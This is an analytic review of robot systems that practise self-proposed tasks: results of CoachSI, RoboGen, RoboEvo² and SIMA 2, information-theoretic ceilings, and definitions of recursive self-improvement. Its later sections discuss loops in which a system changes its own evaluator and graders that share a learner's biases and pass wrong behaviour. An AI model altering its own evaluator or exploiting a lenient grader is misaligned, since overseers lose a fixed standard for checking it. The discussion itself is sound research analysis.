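The coach is Qwen3.8-27B, a frozen vision-language model. It uses the camera images to pick the next unfinished step from a list, such as turning on the burner after the croissant is in the pan. The policy receives that step as its instruction and produces all the movements. The system keeps only the recordings of successful attempts and replaces the coach's instructions in them with the original task. It then trains the policy on a mix of these recordings and human demonstrations. After this training, the policy works without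 the coach.

The policy has one network that predicts future video and another that turns the prediction into movements. Training changes only the video network. Tao and colleagues tested each policy in 1,080 episodes across 18 long tasks in unseen simulated kitchens.

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Starting policy | 47.4% |
| Starting policy with the coach present, no training | 41.9% |
| Trained on more human demonstrations | 49.4% |
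| Trained on its own successes | 51.9% |
| Trained on coached successes, coach sees only images | 56.8% |
| Trained on coached successes, coach reads the simulator's state | 59.3% |

With the coach present, the score fell to 41.9%, even though the coach rescued 28.7% of the episodes that the policy failed alone. Those rescues should have added about 15 points, so the coached policy must have failed more than 40% of the episodes that it completed alone. Some of those failures would have happened on a repeat without the coach, but Tao and colleagues say that the coach also redirects attempts that were going well. Training works better because the system discards those attempts and keeps the successes.

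Replacing the coach's step-by-step instructions in the recordings was essential. When they were left in, the trained policy reached only 51.7%, about the same as without a coach.

The paper's claim that one instruction "resolves" a stall is too strong. A perfect coach made the policy 4.6 times as likely to finish the next step, a gain of 10.5 percentage points. These figures imply a rise from about 3% to about 13%, so most attempts remained stalled even with the coach.

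### How much the large model already knew

A sceptic could say that these systems produce nothing new. GPT-6 Astra, Claude and Qwen already contain a lot of knowledge about household tasks, and the loop may only move that knowledge into a smaller policy or a saved program.

Several results suggest that the models had much of this skill before any practice. On stalled attempts, a Qwen model with no extra training that saw only images gave 91% of the benefit of a perfect coach, so it could already identify the next step. The network that produces movements never changed, and Tao and colleagues conclude that it already had the skills. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, Claude wrote programs without being able to run them, and the better of two drafts succeeded on 76% to 98% of hidden layouts, depending on the task. That competence can't have come from practice in the loop, though Claude's original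 training may have included RoboTwin's code.

The choice of model also matters in RoboEvo². The final policy reached 84.1% by itself with GPT-6 Astra as the teacher and 76.0% with Qwen3.8-27B, so the weaker teacher still produced most of the gain.

The loop adds competence as well as moving knowledge from the large model to the policy. In the first round on LIBERO-PRO, GPT-6 Astra solved 49.1% of the tasks using the starting policy, the starting harness and repeated repairs. Eight rounds later, the policy alone solved 84.1%, which is more than the model and the policy could manage together at the start. The additional information came from trials in the simulator. GPT-6 Astra could suggest several ways to pull a drawer, and the trials showed which one worked with that gripper and handle.

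Liu and colleagues' final training stage is the clearest case. After the eight rounds, they trained the policy further by ordinary reinforcement learning, using only simulated attempts and rewards for success. The policy then reached 94.8% on its own, compared with 90.5% for the earlier policy with GPT-6 Astra and the harness. This stage added 10.7 points without a language model, so the gain is evidence for ordinary reinforcement learning rather than for the harness.

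A harness can hold new information too. In Bai and colleagues' EmbodiedEvo system, a frozen GPT-6 Astra saves programs and lessons from one practice scene per task. With this material, its success rate on new scenes rose from 8.50% to 30.17%. Two other models given the same material improved by 8.86 and 5.50 points. The saved material must have contained information that GPT-6 Astra lacked or couldn't reliably derive during an episode.

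CoachSI falls between the two readings. After training, the policy reached 59.3%, higher than it had managed before, either alone or with the coach. But training on its own successes had already added 4.5 of the 11.9 points, so the coach accounts for the other 7.4. The training data contained only attempts that the policy had completed with the coach and human demonstrations that it had trained on before. The policy became more reliable at long tasks without learning any new movements.

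## Do the fixed parts set a ceiling?

CoachSI's policy learned no new movements, and part of it stayed frozen. In RoboGen, the task proposer, the physics engine and the method of writing rewards stay fixed. If these fixed parts limit what a robot can learn, more practice can bring the robot closer to that limit but not past it.

The argument for a ceiling is that the robot never practises a task the proposer doesn't propose, can't learn to handle an effect the simulator leaves out, and keeps any mistake the grader counts as a success. A better learning algorithm or more computing time wouldn't remove these limits. One good part also can't make up for a bad one, since even a perfect physics engine doesn't help the robot learn a task that is never proposed.

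For example, RoboGen prompts GPT-4 not to propose cleaning the object, so the robot presumably won't practise wiping the inside of a microwave, however long the loop runs.

### Schaul's coverage condition

The part of this argument about tasks resembles a condition Schaul calls coverage. A self-improving agent determines which data it learns from, and Schaul argues that those data must stay broad enough "everywhere the observer cares about", where the observer is whoever judges the agent from outside. Without enough coverage, the agent may drift, overfit or settle into a narrow range of behaviour.

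This condition is hard to meet because the observer usually withholds the test tasks. The system can't simply work through them, so it has to look for its own gaps, which reinforcement learning researchers call exploration. A good grader isn't enough. Schaul points out that even if the feedback never ranks a worse behaviour above a better one, the agent may never find the better one. Suppose a microwave door opens only if the gripper lifts the handle slightly before pulling. A correct grader would reward that movement, but a policy that always pulls straight back would never receive the reward.

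RoboGen's coverage depends on its starting points as well as on GPT-4. The seed tasks and the objects without moving parts restrict it only weakly, because Wang and colleagues use them as hints. Objects with moving parts restrict it more, because the task has to use the object that the program selected, and a file in the dataset determines which of its parts can move. If no file describes a sewing machine with a working pedal, no prompt will give the robot one to practise on. The larger library of 3D objects may well have a sewing machine, but perhaps one whose parts don't move, like the printer with the fixed tray.

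RoboGen's variety scores compare the generated tasks with one another, so they don't measure coverage in this sense. A set of tasks can be very varied and still miss most of what a household needs. To measure coverage, someone would have to list the wanted tasks first and then count how many the loop generates.

### A worked example

The following illustration uses invented numbers to show how the limits combine. Let $c$ be the coverage, the share of the tasks we care about that the loop generates, and $v$ the share of those with a valid scene and reward. The robot succeeds at the valid tasks at a rate of $s$ in simulation, and a share $t$ of that success transfers to a physical robot. On all the other tasks, which it has never properly practised, it succeeds at a rate of $g$. Its average success over all the tasks we care about is then

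$$J = c\,v\,s\,t + (1 - c\,v)\,g .$$

Take $c = 0.7$, $v = 0.9$, $t = 0.8$ and $g = 0.1$. Early in training, with $s = 0.4$,

$$J = 0.7 \times 0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.8 + (1 - 0.63) \times 0.1 \approx 0.24 .$$

Practice that raises $s$ to 0.9 lifts $J$ to about 0.49. Even at $s = 1$, $J$ reaches only about 0.54. The robot then never fails a valid task in simulation, but it still fails nearly half the time in the real world.

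The next table changes one number at a time, starting from an early stage of practice and from a late one.

| Change | Gain in $J$ when $s = 0.4$ | Gain in $J$ when $s = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| $s$ rises to 1 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| $c$ rises to 1 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| $t$ rises to 1 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| $v$ rises to 1 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| $g$ rises to 0.4 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Early on, more practice helps by far the most. Once the robot is good at what it practises, better coverage helps most, followed by better transfer. Other starting values would give a different order. Only about an eighth of FATE's unchecked tasks were feasible, and with $v$ that low the ceiling would drop from 0.54 to about 0.16. Repairing the tasks would then help more than any other change in the table.

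The figure of 0.54 also assumes that practice leaves $g$ at 0.1. A policy that has opened forty kinds of door will probably do better on the forty-first. If $g$ rises to 0.4 while $s$ rises to 0.9, $J$ reaches 0.60, which is above the supposed ceiling. In the extreme case, the robot does as well on unpractised tasks as on practised ones, so $g = st$ and the formula reduces to $J = st$, which doesn't depend on coverage.

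How strictly coverage limits the robot therefore depends on how well the policy generalizes. In RoboGen, practice does not raise $g$, because there is no single policy that could attempt a new task. Yu and Liu's combined policies did well on held-out tasks, and SIMA 2 improved in natural scenes after practising in urban ones, so $g$ can rise when one policy learns from all the practice.

(The formula is generous in one respect. It treats a faulty task as if the robot had never practised it, but the reversed reward for folding a chair would teach the robot to do the opposite of what people want.)

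### The information argument

Neither a learned simulator nor the loop as a whole can get new facts about the world from its own output. Let $W$ stand for the facts about the real world that matter to the robot, such as whether microwave doors have latches. Let $B$ stand for everything the loop starts with, including GPT-4's weights, the physics engine, the object files, the prompts and the training code. The loop also uses random numbers, $R$. Since the loop is a computation, $B$ and $R$ determine the final policy weights, $\theta = F(B, R)$.

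Mutual information, $I(X;Y)$, measures in bits how much knowing $Y$ reduces uncertainty about $X$. By a standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, computing on some data can't add information about anything outside them. For the loop, this gives

$$I(W;\theta) \;\le\; I(W;B,R) \;=\; I(W;B).$$

The random numbers drop out because they have nothing to do with the world or with the starting parts.

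If two worlds differ only in whether microwave doors have latches, and the loop's starting parts are the same in both, then with the same random numbers the loop will do the same computation in both and finish with the same weights. No amount of practice can therefore reveal whether the doors have latches, a fact worth one bit if both worlds are equally likely.

The bound is usually far from tight, though. GPT-4 has learned from a lot of text about latches, so $B$ probably contains this fact even if the engine leaves it out. However, RoboGen has no way to get it from GPT-4's weights into the engine's physics. *FATE*'s checking model, which looks for implausible scenes, might provide one, but it can repair only what the engine can represent.

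### Information and skill

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2018, learned chess and other board games by playing against itself. Its developers gave it the rules and a training method but no human games, and it became better than human players. The rules and the test for who had won never changed. Apart from random numbers, those simple starting parts completely determined the final network, so by the usual measures of information AlphaZero learned almost nothing.

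*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses AlphaZero to show what those measures miss. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, and a player with unlimited computing time could work it out without practising. Classical information theory assumes such a player. For a player with limited computing time, knowing the rules is very different from having a network that plays well.

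A simulated door is similar. The engine's equations determine which movements will open it, but neither GPT-4 nor RoboGen's developers can tell from the equations what those movements are. The policy finds a movement that works over a million steps of practice. The task proposer doesn't need the skill, because it only has to name the task. Gemini set tasks for SIMA 2 in games that Gemini itself played very badly.

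Finzi and colleagues propose a measure, epiplexity, of how much structure a learner with limited computing time can extract from data. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) gives a compact definition, in which epiplexity is the size of the model that describes the data most briefly within a fixed computing budget. If $\lvert P\rvert$ is the size of a model $P$ in bits, and $T$ the time it may use, then

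$$P_T^{*} = \arg\min_{P \text{ runs in time } T} \Big\{ \lvert P\rvert + \mathbb{E}\Big[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\Big] \Big\}, \qquad S_T(X) = \lvert P_T^{*}\rvert .$$

The second term in the braces counts the bits needed to record whatever the model fails to predict. A larger model is worthwhile only if it reduces this count by more bits than its extra size adds. A rough way to estimate $S_T$ is to train a neural network on the data, plot its loss, and take the area between the curve and its final level. The area is large when the loss falls steadily over a long period. It is small when the network learns the data at once, or when the data are pure noise and the loss never falls.

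Finzi and colleagues tested whether a fixed rule can produce such structure. They used a row of 64 cells, each on or off. At each step, a rule sets every cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. They ran three of the 256 possible rules for 48 steps from random starting rows and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. With rule 15, the model learned the pattern almost immediately. With rule 30, the results were effectively random to the model, and it learned essentially nothing. With rule 54, the loss fell slowly as the model learned a lot of structure. The three programs are about equally short and take the same amount of computing.

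A fixed simulator can provide a great deal to learn, but it won't always, and running it for longer doesn't guarantee that it will. Finzi and colleagues also make clear that the structure in data with high epiplexity won't necessarily help with a particular task. For example, a policy could learn plenty of structure from a physics engine's errors.

This is consistent with the information argument, but it shows how much room there is below the limit. The loop can never exceed $J^{*}(B)$, the highest average success that any policy computed from the starting parts could achieve. For AlphaZero, this limit is perfect play, far above what its designers could do.

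A household robot's limit may be much lower. In terms of the worked example, AlphaZero had $c = v = t = 1$, so $J$ was equal to $s$. It had one game to learn, the simulator was the game itself, and the rules determined the winner. RoboGen has none of these advantages. AlphaZero is good evidence that fixed parts needn't hold a learner to its designers' level, but we can infer little from it about how well a robot trained in an imperfect simulator could do in a real kitchen.

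### Information that arrives while the robot works

The information bound applies to the policy's weights when training ends. It doesn't cover what the robot observes afterwards. In a real kitchen, cameras and joint sensors keep supplying new data, and a policy can learn in simulation how to use that data.

Finzi and colleagues give a small example of this kind of learning. They generated sequences of 512 symbols from random tables that gave the probability of each symbol following another. The model received each table with some entries hidden. To predict the sequence well, it had to estimate the hidden probabilities from the earlier symbols, and it learned to do so. The program that generated the sequences never had to estimate anything, because it had the whole table.

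A robot could learn something similar from domain randomization. If the door's friction varies and the policy can't observe it directly, the policy may learn to pull gently at first, then harder if the door hardly moves. It could then handle real doors whose friction nobody measured. This requires a policy that takes recent movements into account, but RoboGen's small networks apparently receive only the current state.

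The same habit might even open a latched door by luck. But if the latch needs a different movement, such as pressing a button, practice on stiff doors won't help. So not knowing a fact about the world seriously limits the robot only when the right behaviour depends on that fact and the robot can't discover it in time.

### Combining known tasks into new ones

A robot that can open a door, lift a bowl and turn a knob might heat soup even if nobody proposed the whole task. In *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*, Momennejad and Raileanu (2026) describe this generally, using a set $P$ of primitives, the smallest reusable operations, and a set $C$ of ways to combine them, such as putting them in sequence or repeating them. The closure, $\mathcal{L}(P, C)$, is everything that can result. They hypothesize that a small, finite $P$ can have an unbounded closure.

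A robot with ten basic skills has 100,000 possible sequences of five. Most would be pointless, but some would be useful tasks that the proposer never listed. Practice can raise $g$ through such sequences, so the coverage ceiling is much looser than a count of proposed tasks suggests.

A robot that can combine its skills in infinitely many ways still can't do every task. If none of its skills involves twisting, no sequence of them will unscrew a jar. The robot has to learn a missing primitive skill through new practice, so the proposer still matters, but there are far fewer primitives than complete tasks for it to cover.

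Long combinations of skills also fail easily. RoboGen's soup-bowl task has seven sub-tasks. If each succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, all seven succeed in $0.9^7 \approx 48\%$ of attempts. At 99% each, the whole task succeeds 93% of the time. More practice on skills the robot already performs fairly well can therefore greatly improve its success on long tasks. The independence assumption is probably optimistic, because each skill has to start from the scene the previous one left.

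Momennejad and Raileanu doubt that existing skill libraries achieve this kind of combination. In Voyager, the language model's weights determine how the agent combines its stored skills, and nothing ensures that the skills are minimal. They argue that reuse in open-ended systems is often closer to replaying a skill in a similar situation than to taking it apart and recombining the pieces. They report no robot experiment to support their framework. The nearest evidence is the RATs skill library, which gave another agent a real but limited benefit, raising its success rate by about nine points in a simulator where RATs had never practised.

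### What training the proposer can change

A language model could propose almost any task, because when the program samples its answers at random, almost any text has some chance of appearing. But some tasks come up too rarely to be reached in practice. Suppose each task takes three hours of training, and a particular useful task comes up once in 100,000 proposals. One machine would need about 34 years, on average, to reach it. If training the proposer made the task a hundred times more likely, the wait would be about four months.

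But a reward based only on difficulty doesn't measure whether anyone wants a task done, and coverage could even fall, as the loss of variety in R-Zero's proposer suggests. A better target needs some information about what people want. Schaul suggests that a set of validation tasks, if available, could guide a closed system's exploration, and CompassPlay uses reference problems in roughly this way, though someone outside the loop has to choose the tasks or problems.

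*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) adds the requirement that the tasks keep supplying information the solver can learn. The paper estimates this information, called epiplexity, from the losses of a solver trained on a proposer's tasks. In its small experiments, the shortest description of the data always came partway through training. After that, the length of the model's description grew faster than its predictions improved. Such a test might show that a proposer has run out of useful tasks even when their wording still looks varied, but it wouldn't show whether the remaining structure is relevant to real kitchens.

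The size of the models may also set a limit. Tool-R0's smaller models plateaued early, which suggests that their capacity held them back. Schaul lists capacity as a separate condition. But the generator and solver were the same size, so the experiment doesn't show which of them was too small.

Training the proposer also leaves the simulator and grader unchanged. The proposer might learn to propose many more doors, but none would have a latch if the simulator doesn't model latches.

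### Replacing the proposer from outside

Replacing GPT-4 with a newer model, as Wang and colleagues suggest, can raise the ceiling from outside the loop. The newer model brings in information from its training data, so the starting parts change from $B$ to some $B'$ and the information bound can rise.

In the worked example, a better proposer would mostly raise $c$ and $v$. If the developers also used the newer model as the starting point for the policy, as the SIMA Team did with Gemini, $g$ might rise too. The transfer rate $t$ would probably change little, because the physics engine would be the same.

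Upgrading the fixed parts has had mixed results. Newer models seemed to help when another team reran RoboGen's code, and a stronger teacher helped in RoboEvo², but a larger proposer barely helped R-Zero's smaller solver. These experiments differ in too many ways for a firm explanation. One possible explanation is that an upgrade may help little until a more limiting problem is fixed. In the worked example, better coverage adds little while the robot is still poor at the tasks it practises.

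### Zenil's impossibility result

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, concludes that a model which trains more and more on its own output must get worse. This is a stronger claim than the information argument, under which a system can improve until it reaches a limit.

In the proof, the model in round $t$ produces outputs with distribution $Q_t$, and the real data have distribution $P$. The next model trains to match a mixture of the two,

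$$P'_t = \alpha_t P + (1-\alpha_t)\,Q_t ,$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the share of the training signal that comes from outside. The result assumes that $\alpha_t$ shrinks towards zero, that each round uses a finite sample, and that the aim of training is to match the mixture as closely as possible.

Under these assumptions, rare outputs tend to disappear. An output with a probability of one in a thousand has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of a thousand, and a model that matches that sample closely will rarely produce it again. The model also drifts. If $\mu_t$ is the average of some feature of its outputs, $\mu_P$ the true average and $\xi_t$ the sampling error, then

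$$\mu_{t+1} = (1-\alpha_t)\,\mu_t + \alpha_t\,\mu_P + \xi_t .$$

With a constant $\alpha$ of 0.1, each round removes a tenth of the accumulated error, and the variance of $\mu$ levels off at about five times that of a single round's sampling error. With $\alpha = 0$, nothing pulls the average back, and after 100 rounds the variance is 100 times as large. (If each round used a much larger sample than the last, the errors would shrink and the drift could stop, so the limited sample size matters.)

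This result doesn't apply to a policy that practises in a physics engine. Zenil counts simulator outcomes as outside signal, along with fresh data and outputs that an external verifier has checked. The policy can't change the engine, so this signal doesn't fade as training goes on. Reinforcement learning also changes the policy to earn more reward rather than to reproduce its past behaviour.

Zenil argues that AlphaZero escapes the impossibility result for much the same reason, because it has a perfect verifier. He adds that the result holds wherever no formal, executable environment contains the truth. A physics engine is an executable environment, but it contains the truth only about the simulated kitchen. It keeps the policy consistent with the engine's physics but doesn't bring the policy closer to real physics.

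Zenil's argument applies more directly to other parts of the loop. A learned simulator that trained only on its own video would satisfy his assumptions almost exactly. The simulator in *XPACE* avoids this because its targets are recorded videos. Zenil also expects a learned grader to deteriorate if it trains on its own judgments. CoachSI and RoboEvo² are harder to classify. Their policies train on their own attempts, which resembles Zenil's loop, but a success check decides which attempts to keep and so adds outside signal in every round.

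A later, more cautious version of Zenil's paper accepts that a neural network can produce a new proposition. Its criterion is whether a proposed law, mechanism or design survives a test whose outcome the model's current beliefs don't determine. Simulator trials provide such a test for many robot skills, because a language model's beliefs don't affect whether a simulated drawer opens.

In their survey of recursive self-improvement, Chen, Wang and Qu read Zenil's result as a limit on unbounded improvement without a continuing outside signal. They point out that none of the theoretical limits they discuss, including this one, restricts how much a system can gain from bounded improvement directed by people. They also list the minimum outside signal a loop needs to keep improving as an open problem, because nobody has measured it. We therefore can't say whether the one robot that supplies Rollback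 with real attempts is far more than enough or barely enough.

### Which limits are strict

The argument that the fixed parts set a ceiling combines claims of different strength. Some follow from logic or mathematics, but those usually restrict the robot less than they seem to.

| Fixed part | What it strictly rules out | Why the robot may still succeed | Closest measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task proposer and object library | Practice on tasks and objects that never appear | Skills can carry over or combine | Trained and frozen proposers compared on text tasks; no measurement of coverage for robots |
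| Simulator | Learning from effects it leaves out | A policy can be robust, or adapt while it works | Ball tossing gained about 1 point in a frozen simulator and 14 in an updated one |
| Grader | Correction of consistent errors that it passes | Random errors mainly slow learning down | Moving a toy onto a towel reached 10% with one model as grader and 75% with a person |
| All starting parts together | More information about the world than they contained | Skill can grow a lot without new information | None for robots; AlphaZero shows how large the gap can be |

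The measurements for the simulator and the grader are the best evidence that fixed parts can hold a robot back in practice. The ball-tossing result comes closest to showing a real ceiling, because a policy that practised in the frozen simulator hardly improved. But both experiments stopped after a set amount of training, so a policy that was still improving slowly could look like one that had reached its limit. A fixed simulator can also leave room for large gains. In RISE, policies gained 50 to 60 points on physical tasks while the learned simulator stayed fixed.

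To show that a ceiling exists, developers would have to train until the score stops rising, replace one fixed part, and see whether the score starts rising again. The three-bowl stacking task would be a good candidate, because Bai and colleagues suspect that the fixed motion planner caused the accidents that kept their agent's programs from passing. Developers could give the same agent a planner that avoids the bowls and see whether its programs pass.

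## Does practice on self-proposed tasks count as self-improvement?

Suppose the developers gave the coding agent a better motion planner, and its programs for stacking bowls began to pass. The robot would have improved, but most people would credit the developers. If the agent had written the new planner itself after studying its accidents, it would seem about right to call that self-improvement. Robots that practise self-proposed tasks fall somewhere in between. Where they fall depends on how we define self-improvement and what we count as part of the robot.

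### Four definitions

Schaul's basic definition of self-improvement concerns an agent in a closed system, which receives nothing from outside. The agent improves itself if its outputs influence what it later learns from and its performance keeps rising. Schaul's examples of this broad definition are reinforcement learning and self-play, which is how AlphaZero learned chess.

Schaul's definition of *recursive* self-improvement is narrower. The agent's outputs must be at least partly the same kind of thing as its inputs, and they must come back to it as inputs. An agent that proves small theorems and then uses them in longer proofs meets both conditions, but a policy that reads positions and outputs movements doesn't, because the simulator has to turn each movement into new positions. He mentions Voyager's skill library as an early example, since its language model writes programs that it can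 reuse.

Chen, Wang and Qu focus on who or what decides that a change is an improvement. In bounded self-refinement, a system improves as measured by a fixed external evaluator. In open-ended recursive self-improvement, the system also changes the evaluator or the machinery that produces improvements, so no fixed external standard keeps it to the original aim. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers they surveyed study bounded self-refinement.

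*SIMA 2* claims "open-ended self-improvement" in a different sense, meaning that the agent could keep inventing and learning new tasks forever. But the agent is still scored with a rubric that people wrote and adjusted, and the loop doesn't rewrite it. SIMA 2 therefore counts as bounded under the survey's definition.

The strictest definition, which comes from an older tradition, requires the improver itself to improve. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design even better machines, which could do the same in turn. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that looks for rewrites, once it has proved the change is beneficial.

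Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, a review of robots that keep learning after deployment, use notation that makes the strict definition easy to state. With the letters changed to avoid a clash with earlier sections, it is

$$s_{k+1} = E(s_k, e_k, m_k), \qquad m_{k+1} = F(m_k, e_k).$$

Here $s_k$ is the robot's state after $k$ updates, including its policy, memory and model of its own body. The robot's recent experience is $e_k$, $E$ is the procedure that updates the robot, and $m_k$ is that procedure's settings. Ordinary practice changes $s$. The strict definition also requires $F$ to change $m$ so that later updates are better, but in RoboGen $m$ never changes.

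Nguyen and colleagues' own criteria for "self-evolution" are easier to meet. The update must come from the robot's experience, address a specific weakness, and last, and the robot must have some way to start it. They place RoboGen at the most autonomous end of their scale because it proposes its own tasks. But RoboGen picks objects at random, regardless of the robot's weaknesses, so it arguably doesn't meet the requirement to address a specific one.

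### Three boundaries

The narrowest definition of the "self" in self-improvement includes only the policy. A wider one includes the automated loop, which adds the task proposer and grader, as well as the simulator, stored notes and code if the system updates them. The widest covers the whole project, including the engineers.

| System | Policy alone | Automated loop | What people add in the whole project |
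|---|---|---|---|
| RoboGen | Broad, separately for each sub-task | Broad, if a growing stock of skills counts as better performance; bounded | Developers can replace GPT-4 and rewrite its prompts |
| SIMA 2 | Broad; partly recursive, because the agent rereads its own text | Broad and recursive; bounded by a fixed rubric | The team adjusted the rubric and can use newer Gemini models |
| R-Zero (proposer and solver) | Broad | Broad, recursive and partly strict; not clearly bounded | Researchers designed the rewards, and another team added vocabulary dropout |
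| WoVR | Broad | Broad, recursive through its generated video, and partly strict; bounded | People chose the tasks and decided when to collect new attempts |
| RoboEvo² | Broad | Broad, recursive through its saved programs, and partly strict; bounded by success checks | People chose the tasks in the main experiments and can replace GPT-6 Astra |

(In the table, "broad" and "recursive" refer to Schaul's definitions, and "bounded" means that the system isn't open-ended in the survey's sense.)

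If the policy is counted as the whole robot, all five systems improve themselves, but mostly only in the broad sense. *SIMA 2* explains that the agent's input includes its own earlier reasoning and replies, which makes its policy partly recursive under Schaul's narrower definition. A robot arm that wrote notes to itself would also qualify, even if the notes were useless. The narrower definition therefore depends more on the format of the agent's inputs and outputs than on whether one improvement leads to another.

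R-Zero is hard to classify at the level of the automated loop. It treats the solver's most common answer as correct, so training the solver also changes the evaluator, although the rule for choosing that answer stays fixed. Absolute Zero has a similar design but checks answers by running a program, so it is clearly bounded.

If the boundary includes the engineers, every system in the table could satisfy all four definitions, because engineers can change anything and can use what they learn from one version to build the next. But the same is true of any ordinary product if its design team is included. The wide boundary becomes more interesting when AI models do much of the engineering. Chen, Wang and Qu cite an essay in which the AI company Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code as of May 2026, while people still mostly chose the research directions.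 Similarly, ENPIRE's coding agents edited robot training code after people had set up the tasks.

The table also shows that, under all of these definitions, whether a system counts as self-improving doesn't depend only on who proposes its tasks. WoVR comes closer to meeting the strict definition than RoboGen does, even though people chose WoVR's tasks and RoboGen proposed its own.

### Does one improvement help to make the next?

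WoVR partly meets the strict definition because new attempts by its improved policy were more useful for the simulator than the same number of attempts by the starting policy. The first improvement therefore made the next one larger. But this is only one step and doesn't show that the process would continue.

RoboEvo² ran for longer. Liu and colleagues call it recursive because a better policy gives the coding agent better movements to use in its repairs, and the policy's remaining failures determine what the agent works on next. Their LIBERO-PRO comparison shows how an improving harness affects the policy's own success rate over three rounds.

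| Round | Harness frozen | Harness improving | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0 |
| 1 | 22.3% | 32.1% | 9.8 points |
| 2 | 28.5% | 42.8% | 14.3 points |
| 3 | 33.6% | 52.3% | 18.7 points |

The difference grows each round, as we would expect if a better harness keeps producing better training data. Even with the harness improving, the policy's gains shrank from 21.1 points in the first round to 10.7 in the second and 9.5 in the third. In the last three of the eight rounds, it gained about 2.6 points per round. Some slowing is unavoidable as the success rate approaches 100%.

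The coding agent's fees also fell, but not as fast as the gains. Liu and colleagues report that they dropped from $430.63 per round to $98.92, probably in large part because there were fewer failures left to repair. The cost per percentage point of improvement rose from about $20 in the first round to about $39 over the last three, at the final per-round price. (These figures leave out the cost of simulation and policy training.) So RoboEvo² provides some evidence that one improvement helps the next, but no evidence of the acceleration that Good had in mind.

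The earlier comparison between March's and June's task proposers tests more directly whether the proposer has become a better improver. RoboGen would score zero on this test because its proposer never changes.

### Practice or teaching?

One reason to call this self-improvement is that the robot can get better without new human data. On RoboTwin, the policy in RoboEvo² reached 77.5% after training on 2,500 ready-made demonstrations and then on 5,000 recordings that the system collected itself. Liu and colleagues found that the same kind of policy reached 67.2% with 7,500 ready-made demonstrations and needed 27,500 to reach 76.8%. SIMA 2 also learned to play the game ASKA without new human gameplay, and in its full training loop a model chose what to practise.

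Fixed surroundings don't seem to be a good reason to deny that practice on self-proposed tasks is self-improvement. A pianist who chooses her own exercises is teaching herself, even though she can't change the piano, the laws of physics or the way her memory works. Schaul points out that even an agent that can rewrite itself completely always has some fixed parts, such as the hardware it runs on. A definition that allowed no fixed parts would therefore rule out every system.

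But the pianist analogy supports accepting a fixed simulator more than it supports accepting a fixed proposer or grader, because a pianist also gets better at choosing exercises and hearing mistakes as she practises. RoboGen's policies learn to open doors, but the system learns nothing about what to practise next. Chen, Wang and Qu describe the same problem in industry, where repeated training on human preferences can preserve a model's learned behaviour without anyone learning how to run the next round better. The study they cite calls this "scientific amnesia".

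A frozen proposer is therefore much like a teacher. In RoboGen, GPT-4 proposes the tasks and writes the rules for scoring them, and only the policy improves. The resemblance is closer in RoboEvo², where the policy trains on solutions that GPT-6 Astra found. A weaker teacher also produced a weaker policy there, so some of the policy's improvement comes from the teacher.

The objection has less force when the proposer knows no more than the learner. Tool-R0's frozen generator was a copy of the untrained solver, yet practice on its tasks produced most of the solver's gain. A program also filtered those tasks, but this is still closer to self-teaching than to learning from an expert. In ASKA, SIMA 2 improved on a fixed list of tasks without a task setter, though Gemini still provided its scores. RoboEvo²'s final stage of reinforcement learning used no language model.

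Another problem with the broad definition is that it covers successful reinforcement learning in general. A policy that trains for a million steps on one door chosen by an engineer qualifies as much as one that practises a hundred self-proposed tasks. Under this definition, practice on self-proposed tasks does count as self-improvement, but who proposed the tasks makes no difference.

For RoboGen, "automated training" seems a better description than "self-improvement". It runs without human involvement, but the component that decides what to learn does not change. "Self-improvement" is more reasonable for WoVR and RoboEvo², because some of what the policy achieves feeds back into the parts that train it.

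### When proposer and policy share a base model

The teacher objection is harder to apply when the teacher and pupil come from the same model family. SIMA 2's agent began as Gemini Flash-Lite, and Gemini models also set its tasks and score its videos, so one could say that Gemini is teaching itself to play games.

The task setter and the agent started as the same model, but that is a weak reason to call this self-improvement. Training changes the agent's weights and leaves the task setter's as they were. The task setter receives only the agent's results, as text in its prompt. Another company's model could presumably do the same job.

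A more useful test is whether learning in one role, proposing or solving tasks, changes the other. Absolute Zero uses one set of weights for both roles, so any update can affect both. R-Zero uses two copies of a model with separate weights, but the solver trains on the proposer's problems and the proposer's reward depends on the solver's results. In SIMA 2, only the agent's weights change. By this test, Absolute Zero has the strongest claim to be one system that improves itself and SIMA 2 has the weakest, although all three start from a single model or family of models.

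A task generator and solver that share weights have a better claim to be one system, but they don't necessarily get better results. Tool-R0 did worse with shared weights than with a separate, frozen generator.

A model given extra information can also teach an exact copy of itself. Chen, Wang and Qu describe a method called self-distillation, in which one copy of a model has additional material in its prompt, such as a worked solution. The other copy trains without this material to match the first copy's predictions word by word.

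Gemini has a similar advantage when it grades SIMA 2's videos. It sees the whole attempt, and recognising that a campfire is out is easier than putting it out. Gemini itself played such games very badly, but its scores were good enough to train an agent to play a new one. This is perhaps the best argument that Gemini taught itself something, although the Gemini model that did the grading did not get better at the game.

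Because the task setter, agent and grader are all Gemini models, they are also more likely to make the same mistakes. Chen, Wang and Qu warn that when the same weights generate and evaluate an answer, the biases in the two steps tend to agree. Suppose all the Gemini models mistook ASKA's rain collector for a well. The task setter might ask the agent to find a well, the agent would walk to the rain collector, and the grader would pass the attempt. Further practice would make the agent more reliable at walking to the rain collector when asked to find a well.

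In one experiment in the survey, models from three companies criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds. Without any outside check, the amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%. A single outside check in the third round got the models making progress again, which suggests how much outside information can help. SIMA 2 gets more outside information than these models did because the game responds to every action, but the game doesn't correct the grader.

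### What depends on the label

The definition of "self-improvement" matters because people use the word to predict how much a system will improve and to decide how closely to watch it.

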